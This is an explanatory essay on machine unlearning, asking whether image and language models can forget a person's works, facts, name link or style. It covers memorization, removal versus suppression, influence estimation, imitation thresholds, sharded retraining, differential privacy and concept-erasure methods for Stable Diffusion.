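# Can an AI model forget a person without forgetting their influence?

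## What it could mean for a model to forget a person

Machine unlearning research tries to remove the effect of chosen data, or of a chosen subject, from a trained model. Gert Cauwenberghs and Tomaso Poggio worked out a version for a simple kind of classifier more than two decades ago and called it "decremental learning". Interest rose after 2016, when the European Union passed its General Data Protection Regulation, a privacy law that lets people demand, with exceptions, the deletion of their personal data. It rose much faster once generative AI arrived. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) reports 810 papers on the subject up to early December 2024, more than half of them from that year.

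The early work dealt mostly with classifiers, models that pick one label from a fixed list, and aimed to remove a person's records. Generative models can produce an unlimited variety of text and pictures, so people now ask companies to remove everything about a person.

Three people might each write to an AI company with the same request, "Take me out." A painter finds that strangers type her name into an image generator to get pictures that look like hers, and she wants her paintings removed from the model and the imitations stopped. A novelist finds that a chatbot can recite pages of his books and will also give writing advice under his name. A politician objects that a chatbot states her home address and speculates about her health, though she has little reason to object to it reporting how she voted.

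The painter and the novelist have real counterparts. The fantasy artist Greg Rutkowski, whose name appeared in more image prompts than Picasso's, joined other artists in asking the company Stability AI to remove their work from its models, according to Harrison Dupré's *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System After He Begs to Be Removed*. He said he worried that AI pictures would flood the internet until he could no longer find his own. The writers' dispute was over the editing tool Grammarly, whose "Expert Review" feature offered machine-written advice in the names of Stephen King, Carl Sagan and many others without their agreement, according to the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*. The company withdrew the feature. The journalist Julia Angwin sued on 11 March 2026, according to Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities*.

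### How training works

A language model generates text by predicting a token, which is a word or fragment of a word, adding it to the text, and predicting again. Its behavior depends on its weights, a very large collection of numbers. To train a model, a developer gathers text and splits it into tokens. Given a stretch of this text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program compares that prediction with the actual next token, then adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. It repeats this across all the text. In an example from *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026), a trained model may rate "cat" above "chair" or "moon" after "The dog barked at the".

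The probability of a whole passage is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one given those before it:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If each of fifty tokens in a passage has a probability of one half, a model will produce the exact passage about once in a thousand trillion attempts. If each has a probability of 0.99, it will do so about three times in five. Researchers use the word memorization for cases like the second, where training has put nearly all the probability on one sequence. Lemley and Cooper gave the fragment "Mr. and Mrs. Durs" to Llama 3.1 70B, a freely downloadable model from Meta with 70 billion weights, and always took the most probable next token. The model reproduced nearly all of the first Harry Potter book, with mostly small differences such as American spelling.

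Diffusion models, which make pictures, are trained differently. Technical experts for both sides agreed on how the training works in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), a case that a photo agency brought in the High Court of Justice over the image generator Stable Diffusion. The training program compresses each picture into a smaller numerical form and adds random noise to it. The network receives this noisy version along with the picture's caption and predicts the noise, and the program adjusts the weights to improve the prediction. Once trained, the network can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time, guided by a text prompt, until a new picture is left.

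One picture barely changes the weights. The program adjusts them after each small batch, and the pictures in a batch often push the weights in different directions. The weights shift consistently only when many pictures share a pattern. This is awkward for the painter, because a single canvas may leave hardly any trace, while a way of handling light that appears in hundreds of canvases, some by other people, may leave a deep one.

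None of this produces a record with her name on it. One of the datasets behind Stable Diffusion took up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the model's early versions fit in a 3.44-gigabyte file, about 64,000 times smaller, so the weights cannot contain all the pictures. The experts nevertheless agreed that the model can produce near-copies of certain training images, most likely those that appeared many times or fit poorly with the rest. A network can generalize and memorize at once, using most of its weights for shared patterns and some for individual items.

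As Lemley and Cooper point out, one can identify exactly which ones and zeros belong to an ordinary computer file. Generally nobody, including the people who built the model, can do this for something a model has learned, so there is no row to delete. *Memory Undone* (Makovska, Fletcher and colleagues, 2026) explains that deleting records from a database therefore does nothing to the models that have already trained on them. A company could erase every file it has of the painter's work, and its image generator would behave as it did before.

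### Four things a model may hold

A request to "take me out" of a model could refer to at least four things, and the model can lose any one of them while keeping the others. It may hold copies of a person's works, in the sense that it can reproduce them. It may hold facts about the person, such as an address, and their likeness, such as their face. It may hold a link between the person's name and the other three, so that typing the name affects the output. And it may hold the person's style or ideas, which students, followers and critics carry too.

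A model could forget a person by losing its copies of their work. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) extracted very large portions of some in-copyright books from Llama models, including books by Rowling and Tolkien. The amount varies enormously by book and model, so the novelist cannot assume that a model contains his. If a model does contain his books and the company removes those copies, the image generator CommonCanvas suggests how much would survive. Its makers trained it only on pictures under Creative Commons licenses, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse, but it still draws a recognizable Mickey when a user types the name. Bogen and colleagues trace this to personal photographs in the training data, such as those from visits to Disney World. Mickey is a character, not a painter,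 but a painter's work could enter training data the same way, because people also photograph murals and gallery walls.

A developer can also remove only facts about a person. For example, they could find every document that gives the novelist's phone number, cut the number out and train a new model on what remains. The novels, the name and the prose style would still be in the data. The Harry Potter result makes it plausible that these would influence the new model as before, since the fragment used as a prompt there names no author and requires no facts about one.

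Stable Diffusion lost its link to Greg Rutkowski's name in November 2022, more or less by accident. Users found that "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer worked as they wanted in the new version 2.0, and some concluded that Stability AI had removed artists. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this. According to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he said the company had kept the artists' works in the training data but changed the text encoder, which turns a prompt into numbers that guide the image. The old encoder, from OpenAI, had been trained on data full of artists and celebrities, unlike the new one. Fortune (2022) gave the same explanation. It comes from an interested party, but he had little obvious reason to invent it, since artists were demanding that their work be removed. Mostaque added that users could restore the names by fine-tuning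 the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Someone later built a generator specifically for Rutkowski's style. If Mostaque was right, a painter who tested version 2.0 by typing in her own name might well have wrongly concluded that her work had been removed.

Similarly, when Grammarly retreated, it took the names of King and Sagan off its product, but removing the feature did not change the underlying GPT models, which had been trained on authors' books.

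The evidence on style is thinner. In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) compared seven ways of editing a target (the person, style or thing that a model is meant to forget) out of Stable Diffusion. They then searched for artificial inputs that would bring it back. Averaged over ten kinds of object and three art styles, a classifier still recognized the target in 71.2% of pictures from one edited model, but in only 6.2% from another, which had been edited with a method called Task Vector. Yet when the researchers covered part of Van Gogh's *Starry Night* and had a model edited with Task Vector fill in the gap, it produced a recognizable *Starry Night*. So a model can resist attempts to bring back a style and still retain something of a particular work. I would not rely on this result too heavily, because the uncovered part of the canvas gives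 a strong hint and few pictures are as widely reproduced as *Starry Night*.

### Removal and suppression

Any of the four things might be forgotten in a model's weights or only in its outputs. The most important distinction is the one Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and legal scholars, draw between removal and suppression. Removal eliminates the effect of chosen training data on the weights, while suppression stops chosen content from appearing in outputs, whatever the weights still hold. Companies and researchers call both "unlearning," so a person who asks for one may easily get the other.

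The sure way to remove data from a model is to train a new one without it, at great expense. That works for discrete items that somebody can find and list beforehand, but not for a pattern that the model learned across many items. In the paper's examples, "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567" is a sentence in the data, and a developer can delete it. But if one document states that Carlos will be at Susan's house for a party on Thursday and another states that her house is in Philadelphia, a model may derive that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. No document states this, so there is no document to delete. What the paper calls higher-order concepts, such as "Marie Curie", "Cubism" and the idea of an artistic style, are even harder to trace to particular documents.

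To remove one of these, a developer has to decide where it ends. Bogen and colleagues use Spiderman as an example. If the developer deletes only the copyrighted images, pictures of people wearing Spiderman costumes at Halloween will remain. Deleting everything related to comic books, spiders, the colors red and blue and the human form may remove Spiderman, but it will also wreck the model. Our painter's canvases could be listed in a catalog, but her manner is spread over those canvases, her students' work and whatever critics have written about her, and there is no obvious rule for where to stop.

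Neither removal nor suppression guarantees the other. After suppression, the information may remain in the weights and appear in response to an unforeseen prompt. After removal, the model may still produce the information, since a model trained on many other phone numbers could generate the deleted one. The politician's health is a more troubling case. Even if the company has removed every document about her, a user can type in her age, her address and a few other details, and a model trained on data about similar people may infer a diagnosis. The inference might be wrong and still harm her.

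A company can suppress unwanted outputs by further changing the model's weights or by adding a filter around the model to catch them. The filter has to recognize the person, so the company may have to keep information about her in order to block it. Bogen and colleagues still suspect that many of the people asking mainly care about suppression. That seems right for Rutkowski, who complained about search results, but not for a novelist who objects to his books being used at all.

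Bogen and colleagues' claim about patterns follows partly from their definition of removal as something done to training data, so it does not settle whether an edit to the weights could destroy a learned pattern outright. Lu and colleagues treat that as a question for experiment. They distinguish between edits that steer a model away from a subject it could still draw and edits that take away its ability to draw it. Bogen and colleagues would class both as suppression, because neither comes with a guarantee about the training data, but the difference could still matter considerably to the painter.

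### Two senses of influence

In the technical literature, the influence of a piece of data is how a model's weights differ from what they would have been without it. In ordinary speech, a person's influence is their effect on a culture, such as how other people paint, write or argue. Whether a model can forget a person without forgetting their influence depends on which meaning is intended, and so does the reason for asking.

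Suppose the company only blocks the painter's name. Her pictures still shape the weights, so the model has kept her influence in the technical sense, and she has good reason to feel cheated. Now suppose the company deletes all her pictures and retrains the model from scratch. This removes their effect on the weights, but her students' pictures are still in the data, and the model learns her way of painting from them. The model has then kept her influence in the cultural sense, and it is much less clear that she has a complaint, because her students made those pictures. If she could have them removed too, she would be deciding what a model may learn from other people's work.

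That power looks worse in the politician's case. Most of what a model holds about her comes from reporters, opponents and voters, and Makovska and colleagues warn that erasure can protect individuals but can also silence people. For all three people, the hard cases are documents that someone else wrote, such as a review that reproduces a painting, a parody of a novel or a hostile biography. The person influences the model's weights through each of these documents. A company that deletes them reduces that influence in the technical sense, but it also removes part of the culture's record.

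## How a person's influence enters a model, and what retraining would leave

The technical sense of influence has an exact definition, and it involves two models. A developer trains the first on a full dataset, D. The second is the retrained model, which starts again from scratch on the same data minus the painter's works, W. The developer then takes some measurement m of each model, such as how closely its pictures resemble her paintings when a user types her name. The influence of her works is the difference:

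Influence(W) = m(model trained on D) − m(model trained on D without W)

Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, state this for a single training example and extend it to groups. With invented numbers, the resemblance might be 0.7 for the full model, 0.6 for the retrained one, and 0.2 for a model trained on nothing like her work. Her own pictures then account for 0.1. The other 0.4 comes from her students, imitators and teachers, and deleting her works doesn't remove it.

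A group of images can influence a model far more than its members do individually. If the dataset holds thirty photographs of one canvas, deleting any one of them changes almost nothing, because the model can learn the same picture from the other twenty-nine. Deleting all thirty may remove the model's copy of the canvas altogether. Scoring her works one by one and adding up the scores can therefore understate her influence.

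Training also involves chance. It starts from random weights and takes the data in random batches, so two runs on identical data produce different models. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore argue for comparing many models trained with the data against many trained without it. In one small artificial task, removing a certain data point barely changed the average prediction but made predictions vary much more between runs. If a single retrained model fails to imitate the painter, that is therefore weak evidence, because the next run might succeed.

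### Estimating influence without retraining

Nobody can afford to retrain a large model once for every picture, so researchers try to estimate influence from the model they already have. They call this data attribution. Its best-known tool is the influence function, which scores how much a training example z contributed to the model's behavior on a query z′:

score(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

L is the model's error on an example. The gradient, ∇L(z), measures how the error on z changes as each weight changes, which determines the direction z pushes the weights during training. H measures how sharply the average error curves around the trained weights, and its inverse corrects for some weights moving more easily than others. The score is high when, after this correction, the training example and the query push the weights in the same direction.

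The formula only estimates the difference between the two models. It calculates the effect of counting one example very slightly less in training, then scales that effect up to estimate full removal. It also assumes that training has reached a point of lowest error, which rarely happens with large networks. For a model with a billion weights, H has a billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it. And since the formula handles examples one at a time, it can miss a group's combined effect, as with the thirty photographs.

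In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three versions of the method on small language models by retraining them. For facts, they trained a model on English Wikipedia and asked it about 3,221 facts that had enough support in the text, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. For each fact the model knew, they deleted every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of the fact. They also deleted sentences that mentioned only one half if that half was a less common name. They then trained a second model on the remaining text.

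Accuracy fell only from 20.5% to 17.3%. The first model got about 660 facts right, and the second got 261 of these wrong but some others right. (With "Warsaw" gone from the data, for example, the model could correctly choose "Prague" as the capital of the Czech Republic.) So about 400 facts survived the deletion of their most obvious source sentences. Some probably survived because the filter missed an unusual spelling, and others because the model could infer them from related text. Some of the losses may be due to chance, since the researchers trained each version only once. The result suggests that deleting every page that states the politician's birthplace might not make a model forget it.

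The estimates did poorly on facts. In the Wikipedia model, at most 26% of the ten sentences that each method ranked as most influential for a fact mentioned both halves of the fact. With the method that did best overall, about two thirds mentioned only one half, such as Paris without France. Some results for grammar were much better, up to 86% for one construction. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that such errors could lead to unfair compensation, which would be a real concern if a company ever paid artists according to these scores.

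When the data is small enough, researchers can check estimates for whole groups. *GUDA* (2026) uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 and pictures in 60 art styles. It compares models trained on 59 of the styles with a substitute that takes less computation, in which an unlearning method removes the remaining style from the full model. The substitute worked well in a simpler test on small photographs sorted by kind of object. The paper concludes that it is valid when the groups are clearly separable, but a painter's work is not clearly separable from that of her imitators.

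### How many pictures it takes

The painter may just want to know how many of her pictures a model needs before it can paint like her. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, call this number the imitation threshold. The direct way to find it is to train one model with a single Van Gogh in its data, another with two, and so on until a model produces recognizable Van Goghs. They estimate that even a search that halved the range at each step would cost about $10 million for one artist with 100,000 pictures.

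They avoided this by comparing many artists within one finished model, rather than varying the number of pictures by one artist across many models. The artists already had different numbers of pictures in the model's training data. If imitation is poor for artists with 50 pictures and good for artists with 500, the threshold lies somewhere between.

They assembled four sets of 400 names: celebrities, politicians, classical artists and modern artists. The models were Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5, whose training data came from a public collection of 2.3 billion captioned images, and Stable Diffusion 2.1, which used a larger collection of 5.85 billion. For each name they went through the same steps:

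1. They searched the captions for the name. On average only 60% of the images they found actually showed the person or the style, so they compared each image with up to ten verified reference images and discarded the ones that did not match. What remained was the count.
2. They generated 1,000 pictures, 200 for each of five prompts such as "A painting in the style of X".
3. They scored how similar these were to the training images, using one network that compares faces and another that compares art styles.

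They then sorted the names by count, ran a standard statistical program that finds points where the average of a sequence jumps, and used the first jump as the threshold.

| Model | Celebrities | Politicians | Classical artists | Modern artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.5 | 364 | 234 | 112 | 198 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 527 | 369 | 185 | 241 |

Verma and colleagues summarize this as 200 to 600 images, but the upper part of that range comes entirely from faces. For art styles, the range is 112 to 241, so having only 150 pictures online is not much reassurance for the painter.

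People mostly agreed with the automatic scores. Fifteen participants rated generated pictures of 40 celebrities, and their judgments of which celebrities the model could imitate matched the threshold 82.5% of the time. For art, one expert judged 20 styles and agreed in 95% of cases, but that is a small sample.

The method rests on three assumptions. One is that artists are interchangeable, so an artist with 300 pictures shows how well the model would have imitated another artist if she had also had 300. The researchers checked this by comparing names whose counts differed by less than ten, and found that the average difference in their scores was almost zero. But positive and negative differences appear to cancel in that average, so individual artists could still differ a lot. Another is that nothing else affects both the number of pictures and how well the model imitates the artist. This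 is doubtful, because famous artists have more pictures online and probably also more duplicates and better captions.

The last assumption is that every image contributes equally to what the model learns, but the study's own exceptions count against it. The model imitated the celebrity Cacee Cobb badly even though she had 706 images, only six of which show her alone. The actor Thandiwe Newton seemed to have only 172 images, yet the model drew her well. Another 12,177 captions spelled her name "Thandie".

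Searching captions for a name can also miss most pictures of the person. To see how many images they had missed, Verma and colleagues ran face recognition on 100,000 random images from the collection. They found Abraham Lincoln's face in 52 of them, and only one had his name in the caption. The captions therefore missed nearly all the pictures of Lincoln in the sample, even if some of the matches were wrong. Verma and colleagues regard the error as negligible because 51 images are a tiny fraction of 100,000. The threshold is best read as a count of images with the person's name in the caption, and the number of images of the person may be much higher.

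The threshold also varies between models. It was higher for Stable Diffusion 2.1 in all four sets, and the researchers suspect that the cause is its different text encoder, the same change that Mostaque blamed for the loss of Rutkowski's name. For politicians, all five models of the first series had nearly the same threshold, which fits this explanation, although 2.1 also had different training data. Newer image generators may well have quite different thresholds.

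### Pupils and imitators

All this assumes that someone can identify her pictures, which art historians have found hard even when they could examine the canvas itself.

Rembrandt ran a busy studio in Amsterdam, where pupils such as Ferdinand Bol learned to paint in his manner. In 1968 a team of Dutch art historians set out to determine which of the paintings attributed to him were his. They studied documents, painting technique and forensic evidence for more than four decades. Their work cut the number of accepted self-portraits by about half and reattributed many other pictures to his pupils. The team's sponsor withdrew its funding in 1998, and when the board voted in 2011 to close the project, about a quarter of his output was still unexamined.

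Some pictures are hard to credit to a single painter. *The Descent from the Cross*, in the National Gallery of Art in Washington, came out of Rembrandt's workshop in the early 1650s. He may have planned the composition, and perhaps drawn it on the canvas, before a pupil, possibly Constantijn van Renesse, painted it. Attributions can also change. The project rejected a small study for *The Raising of the Cross*, but a later scholar reattributed it to Rembrandt.

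Suppose someone asked an AI company to delete Rembrandt's works. A 1960 list of them would include many pictures that a 2014 list would leave out. If the company retrained its model without the works on the 2014 list, it would remove exactly the paintings he made, as far as anyone knows, but keep many that people once mistook for his. The model would still learn Rembrandt's way of handling light from those pictures, and their old captions might still name him.

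A living painter can usually identify her own canvases, but a company with billions of scraped images has to rely on captions and software. Verma and colleagues used a style network called CSD, which turns a picture into a list of numbers and is trained to give similar lists to pictures in similar styles. When they tested the face network on reference photographs of celebrities, the average similarity was always above 0.56 for photographs of the same person and below 0.36 for photographs of different people, so a cutoff between those values made no mistakes. For art, the same-artist and different-artist averages overlapped. Even the best cutoff the researchers could find failed to distinguish Kitagawa Utamaro from Tsukioka Yoshitoshi, two Japanese print artists who worked decades apart.

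Better software might separate those two. It would help less with a good imitator, who tries to make pictures that score the same as the original. A similarity score can show that a generated picture looks like the painter's work, but not whether the model learned this from her or from someone who copied her. Only the comparison with a retrained model could show that.

### A painter with 1,300 pictures in her style

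In an invented example, a painter sends a deletion request to a company whose training set contains 400 of her pictures, all with her name in the caption. The set also contains 900 pictures by her imitators, and 700 of these have captions that name her, such as "forest in the style of" followed by her name. The company deletes some of the pictures and retrains the model from scratch.

| What the company deletes | Pictures left in her style | Of these, with her name in the caption |
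|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,300 | 1,100 |
| Her own 400 | 900 | 700 |
| Her own 400 and the 700 captioned imitations | 200 | 0 |

After the first deletion, the company can truthfully tell her that none of her pictures are in the data. But 700 other pictures still connect her name to her style, which is above the 200-to-600 range and about three times the highest threshold for art. A user who types her name would probably still get something that looks like her work.

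After the second deletion, 200 pictures remain, which is at the bottom of the range and in the middle of the figures for art styles. None of them carries her name, so the threshold from Verma and colleagues, who counted only images with the name in the caption, no longer strictly applies. Typing her name would probably stop producing her style, but the model might still be able to produce it. If one imitator made and signed 150 of the remaining pictures, a user might get the painter's style by typing the imitator's name. The company would also have deleted 700 pictures that belong to other people.

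The comparison assumes that the model learns as much from an imitation as from an original. The threshold partly builds in this assumption, because the researchers' filter would have counted a close imitation with the artist's name in its caption. The model may learn less from loose imitations. If it learned only a quarter as much from each of the 700 imitations as from an original, they would be equivalent to 175 originals, just under the 198 pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.5 needed for a modern artist. In that case, deleting her own works might be enough. Nobody seems to have measured how much a model learns from an imitation compared with an original, but a retraining experiment on a small model could do so.

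### Styles from a few examples

The thresholds apply to a model's original training. Fine-tuning needs far fewer pictures, even if the model has hardly seen any art.

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained an image generator only on photographs. They took a large collection of camera images and removed those with art-related words in their captions, then those that a similarity program rated as close to art. This left 9.1 million images. They inspected 10,000 of these by hand and found about 70 that contained some kind of artwork, mostly sculptures, logos and installations, but no paintings. The whole collection could still contain a couple of thousand paintings, but hardly a useful number by any one artist.

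They also replaced Stable Diffusion's usual text encoder, which had learned from pictures as well as text and might have brought in some knowledge of art. The replacement had learned only from text, so it might encode the fact that Van Gogh painted sunflowers but would have no information about what they looked like.

The researchers then chose 17 artists and gave the model between 9 and 50 paintings by each, 22 on average. They left the main weights unchanged and trained a small add-on for each artist, using captions that described the scene and ended with a made-up word for the style. They trained the model to reproduce the paintings' style when the prompt included that word and to behave as before when it didn't.

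In a study with 42 participants, 76.2% preferred the photograph-trained model's images to those Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced from the artist's name, when asked which better matched the artist's style. The researchers estimate that Stable Diffusion's training data included more than 191 million images containing art. When they applied a stronger style-copying technique to Stable Diffusion, participants chose the photograph-trained model only 31.5% of the time. So exposure to art helps, but a model can imitate an artist's style without much of it.

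Ren and colleagues also used an attribution method to trace where the styles came from. For an imitation Picasso, the five most influential images were all paintings from the small set. For Matisse and Lichtenstein, they were photographs. These attributions are imperfect estimates, but it makes sense that a model could learn about bold color and simple shapes from photographs and need only a few paintings to learn how one artist combines them.

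Even if the company removed all 1,300 of the painter's pictures and retrained, anyone who can fine-tune the new model and has twenty images of her work could bring the style back. Deletion would still stop casual users from getting her style by typing her name into a company's website, and they may be most of the people she is worried about.

### Full and sharded retraining

Full retraining guarantees that the deleted files had no effect on the new weights if the developer retrains every part of the system. An image generator often includes a text encoder that another company trained on other data, which may also include the painter's works. Ren and colleagues had to replace their text encoder for this reason. Even then, a different AI model had written the captions for their photographs, and its training data presumably included some art.

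The main obstacle to full retraining is cost. Ren and colleagues report that training Stable Diffusion 1.4 took 150,000 hours of computing on a high-end graphics chip, and Verma and colleagues cite a cost of $600,000. Both figures are small by the standards of today's largest models. Thousands of people might ask for deletion, and even if a company handled their requests in batches, it would have to retrain for each batch. In *Models in the dark*, Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues (2026) report that experts widely regard full retraining as the most compliant way to carry out an erasure request under European law, though they disagree on whether a person can insist on it (see the section on the law).

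*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) introduced SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated), a method that makes retraining take less computation. The developer divides the training data at random into shards and trains a separate model on each, with no exchange of information between models. The models classify each new input by majority vote. If somebody asks for one example to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model that was trained on its shard. With 20 shards, this takes about a twentieth of the computation needed to retrain them all.

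Slicing reduces retraining time a little further. The developer feeds each shard to its model in portions and saves a copy of the weights before adding each one. To delete an example from the eighth portion, the developer goes back to the copy saved before that portion and retrains from there without the example. This makes retraining at most one and a half times faster on average.

The guarantee is the same as for full retraining, and Bourtoule and colleagues define it in terms of probability. Because training is random, there is no single correct model that deletion should produce. They require instead that training with the data and then unlearning it give exactly the same distribution of possible models as training without it. One consequence is that nobody can prove deletion by pointing at the weights, since two models can differ without any difference in their data. The proof lies in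 the procedure, and an outsider has to trust that the company followed it. (Tests against a retrained model come later.)

On two simple tasks, SISA lost less than two percentage points of accuracy and was faster than full retraining, by 2.45 times for recognizing house numbers and 4.63 times for classifying purchases. On the harder task of sorting photographs into 1,000 categories, it was only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by more than 19 points because each model was trained on too few examples of each category. Starting from a model already trained on public data reduced the loss of accuracy considerably. But if the painter's works are in that public data, the guarantee no longer covers them.

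The savings also shrink quickly as the number of deletions grows. If a company deletes K examples at once from a dataset of N examples in S shards, the expected number of examples it must train on again is

N × (1 − (1 − 1/S)ᴷ) − K

With 20 shards, one deletion means retraining on about 5% of the data. Twenty deletions spread at random would mean retraining on about 64%, and sixty on about 95%. This fits the researchers' finding that the benefit disappears beyond about three deletions per shard. The painter's 400 works, if scattered at random, would almost certainly fall in every shard, so the company would have to retrain everything.

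A company that expected her request could put all her works in one shard, much as Bourtoule and colleagues suggest for groups of people who are likely to ask for deletion. But it would have to do this before training, and the imitations would still be spread across the other shards unless the company could recognize those too. Sharding is also harder to apply to image generators. Twenty classifiers can vote on whether a picture shows a cat, but it is much less clear how twenty generators should vote on what a new picture should look like.

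### Why differential privacy does not cover a career

Another approach is to train the model so that no record matters much to begin with. Differential privacy makes this precise. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let A be any set of models that training might produce. A training method M is ε-differentially private if

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ A)

for every such pair and every A. When ε is small, the two probabilities are nearly equal, so the result of training reveals very little about whether any given record was in the data. In practice, developers limit how far each example can push the weights and add random noise.

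Bourtoule and colleagues reject differential privacy as a form of unlearning because ε, which bounds each record's effect, is never zero. If it were, no record could have any effect and the model could not learn. Still, if ε is 0.1, adding or removing one picture can raise the probability of any outcome by at most about 11%, and a painter with one picture in the data might reasonably be satisfied with that.

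Her 400 pictures are a different matter. To get from the full dataset to one without her, remove the pictures one at a time. Each removal can change the probability by a factor of up to e^ε, and the factors multiply:

P(M(D) ∈ A) ≤ e^ε × e^ε × … × e^ε × P(M(D without k records) ∈ A) = e^(kε) × P(M(D without k records) ∈ A)

So the bound for k records is kε. With ε at 0.1 and 400 pictures, the bound is 40, and e⁴⁰ is more than 200 million billion. The actual effect of her pictures could be much smaller, but a guarantee that allows a factor this large gives her no useful protection. Protecting all 400 pictures as strongly as one would require an ε of 0.00025, which would probably mean adding so much noise that the model learned very little from anyone.

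Differential privacy is designed to hide what is peculiar to one record while letting the model learn what many records have in common, which includes the style that many of her pictures share. A developer could define "one record" as everything by one artist, so that the bound covered all 400 of her pictures. This would require more noise and a reliable list of who made what. The model could still learn her style from her imitators' 900 pictures, since each imitator would count as a separate artist.

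## Editing an artist out of an image generator

Retraining a model from scratch is too expensive to repeat for every artist who asks to be removed. Since 2023, researchers have developed a much faster method called concept erasure, which edits an image generator's weights so that it no longer produces a named subject or style. Some of these edits take less than a minute. They require the trained model and the artist's name, but none of the artist's pictures.

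### How a name steers a picture

At each step of generation, a diffusion model predicts the noise in the unfinished picture x twice, once with the prompt and once without. The program then combines the two predictions:

noise to remove = ε(x, no prompt) + α × [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x, no prompt)]

Here ε is the model's prediction, and the part in brackets is the difference the prompt makes. The multiplier α is greater than 1 (often 7.5), so the program exaggerates this difference. If the prompt is a painter's name, the brackets contain whatever the model associates with that name.

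The name reaches the picture through layers called cross-attention. The text encoder first turns each token of the prompt into a list of numbers, c. Two grids of weights, W_k and W_v, then turn c into a key and a value:

k = W_k c and v = W_v c

Each region of the unfinished picture produces a query, q. The better q matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the region receives. In "a harbor in the style of Kelly McKernan", the regions that will become boats may draw mostly on "harbor", while the artist's name may affect the whole picture. The rest of the network gets information about the prompt only through these layers, but it holds much of the model's ability to draw. For example, some of its layers contribute to the look of a car whether or not the word "car" is in the prompt.

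### Erased Stable Diffusion

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, introduced a method called Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which turns the guidance formula against the artist. It works as follows:

1. The developer makes a copy of the model to edit and keeps the original frozen.
2. The edited copy starts generating a picture from the artist's name and stops partway.
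3. The original predicts the noise in this unfinished picture, once with the name and once without.
4. The program combines the two predictions into a target.
5. It adjusts the copy's weights so that its own prediction, given the name, moves closer to the target.

The program repeats steps 2 to 5 a thousand times. The target is the unprompted prediction minus a multiple of the difference the name makes:

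target = ε(x, no prompt) − η × [ε(x, name) − ε(x, no prompt)]

The multiplier η sets the strength of the edit and is normally 1. Suppose, as an invented example, that a prediction is a single number, 5 without the name and 7 with it. The edited model's target for the name is 3, which is 2 below the prediction without the name. When someone later types the name, the guidance formula multiplies this difference of −2 by α. With α at 7.5, the original model would have given 5 + 15 = 20, and the edited one gives 5 − 15 = −10. Typing the name now moves the picture away from the style about as strongly as it used to move it towards the style.

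The developer also has to choose which weights to adjust. One version, ESD-x, changes only the cross-attention weights, so the edit takes effect mainly when the artist's name is in the prompt. Another, ESD-u, changes the other layers. When the researchers used ESD-u to remove Van Gogh's style, it also removed aspects of that style from pictures in many other artists' styles. They recommend ESD-x for artists and ESD-u for things like nudity, which can appear even when the user hasn't asked for it.

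"Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models" tested ESD-x on five targets that people had reported Stable Diffusion imitating: the artists Kelly McKernan, Thomas Kinkade, Tyler Edlin and Kilian Eng, and the series *Ajin: Demi-Human*. The study used 40 prompts for each target, such as "Art by" followed by the name, and a set of 1,000 generated pictures. Thirteen participants gave about 170 ratings each. For each rating, they saw five real works by the artist and one other picture, and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made it.

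| The further picture | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Real work by the artist | 3.85 |
| Unedited Stable Diffusion | 3.21 |
| Real work by a similar artist | 3.16 |
| Stable Diffusion told to avoid the artist's name | 2.22 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers away from the style during generation | 2.00 |
| ESD-x | 1.12 |

Unedited Stable Diffusion rated slightly higher than a real artist with a similar style. After the edit, its rating fell almost to the bottom of the scale, far below the similar artist's, as one would expect if the edit pushes pictures away from the style. The sample of thirteen people is small, but the gap is very large.

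### Choosing what the model draws instead

ESD specifies what the picture should move away from but not what it should move toward. In *Ablating Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Kumari, Shechtman and colleagues (2023) had the developer choose a replacement, called an anchor, which should be broader than the target or similar to it. Examples are "cat" for the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat and "painting" for Van Gogh.

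To remove a style, they collect 200 prompts about paintings in general and have the model generate 1,000 pictures from them. They then add "in the style of Van Gogh", or a variation on it, to each prompt. The program adds noise to a picture and adjusts the weights to shrink this difference:

‖ε(x, "painting of olive trees") − ε(x, "painting of olive trees in the style of Van Gogh")‖

The method holds the model's prediction for an ordinary painting fixed and moves its prediction for a Van Gogh towards it. Afterwards, someone who asks for Van Gogh's olive trees gets an ordinary painting of olive trees. The edit takes about five minutes per target.

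Kumari and colleagues also tried running training in reverse, so that the model got worse at generating the target, but this damaged closely related subjects more. If they changed only the numbers that represent the name, a small spelling mistake in the prompt could bring the target back. Changing the cross-attention weights instead made the removal much more resistant to misspellings.

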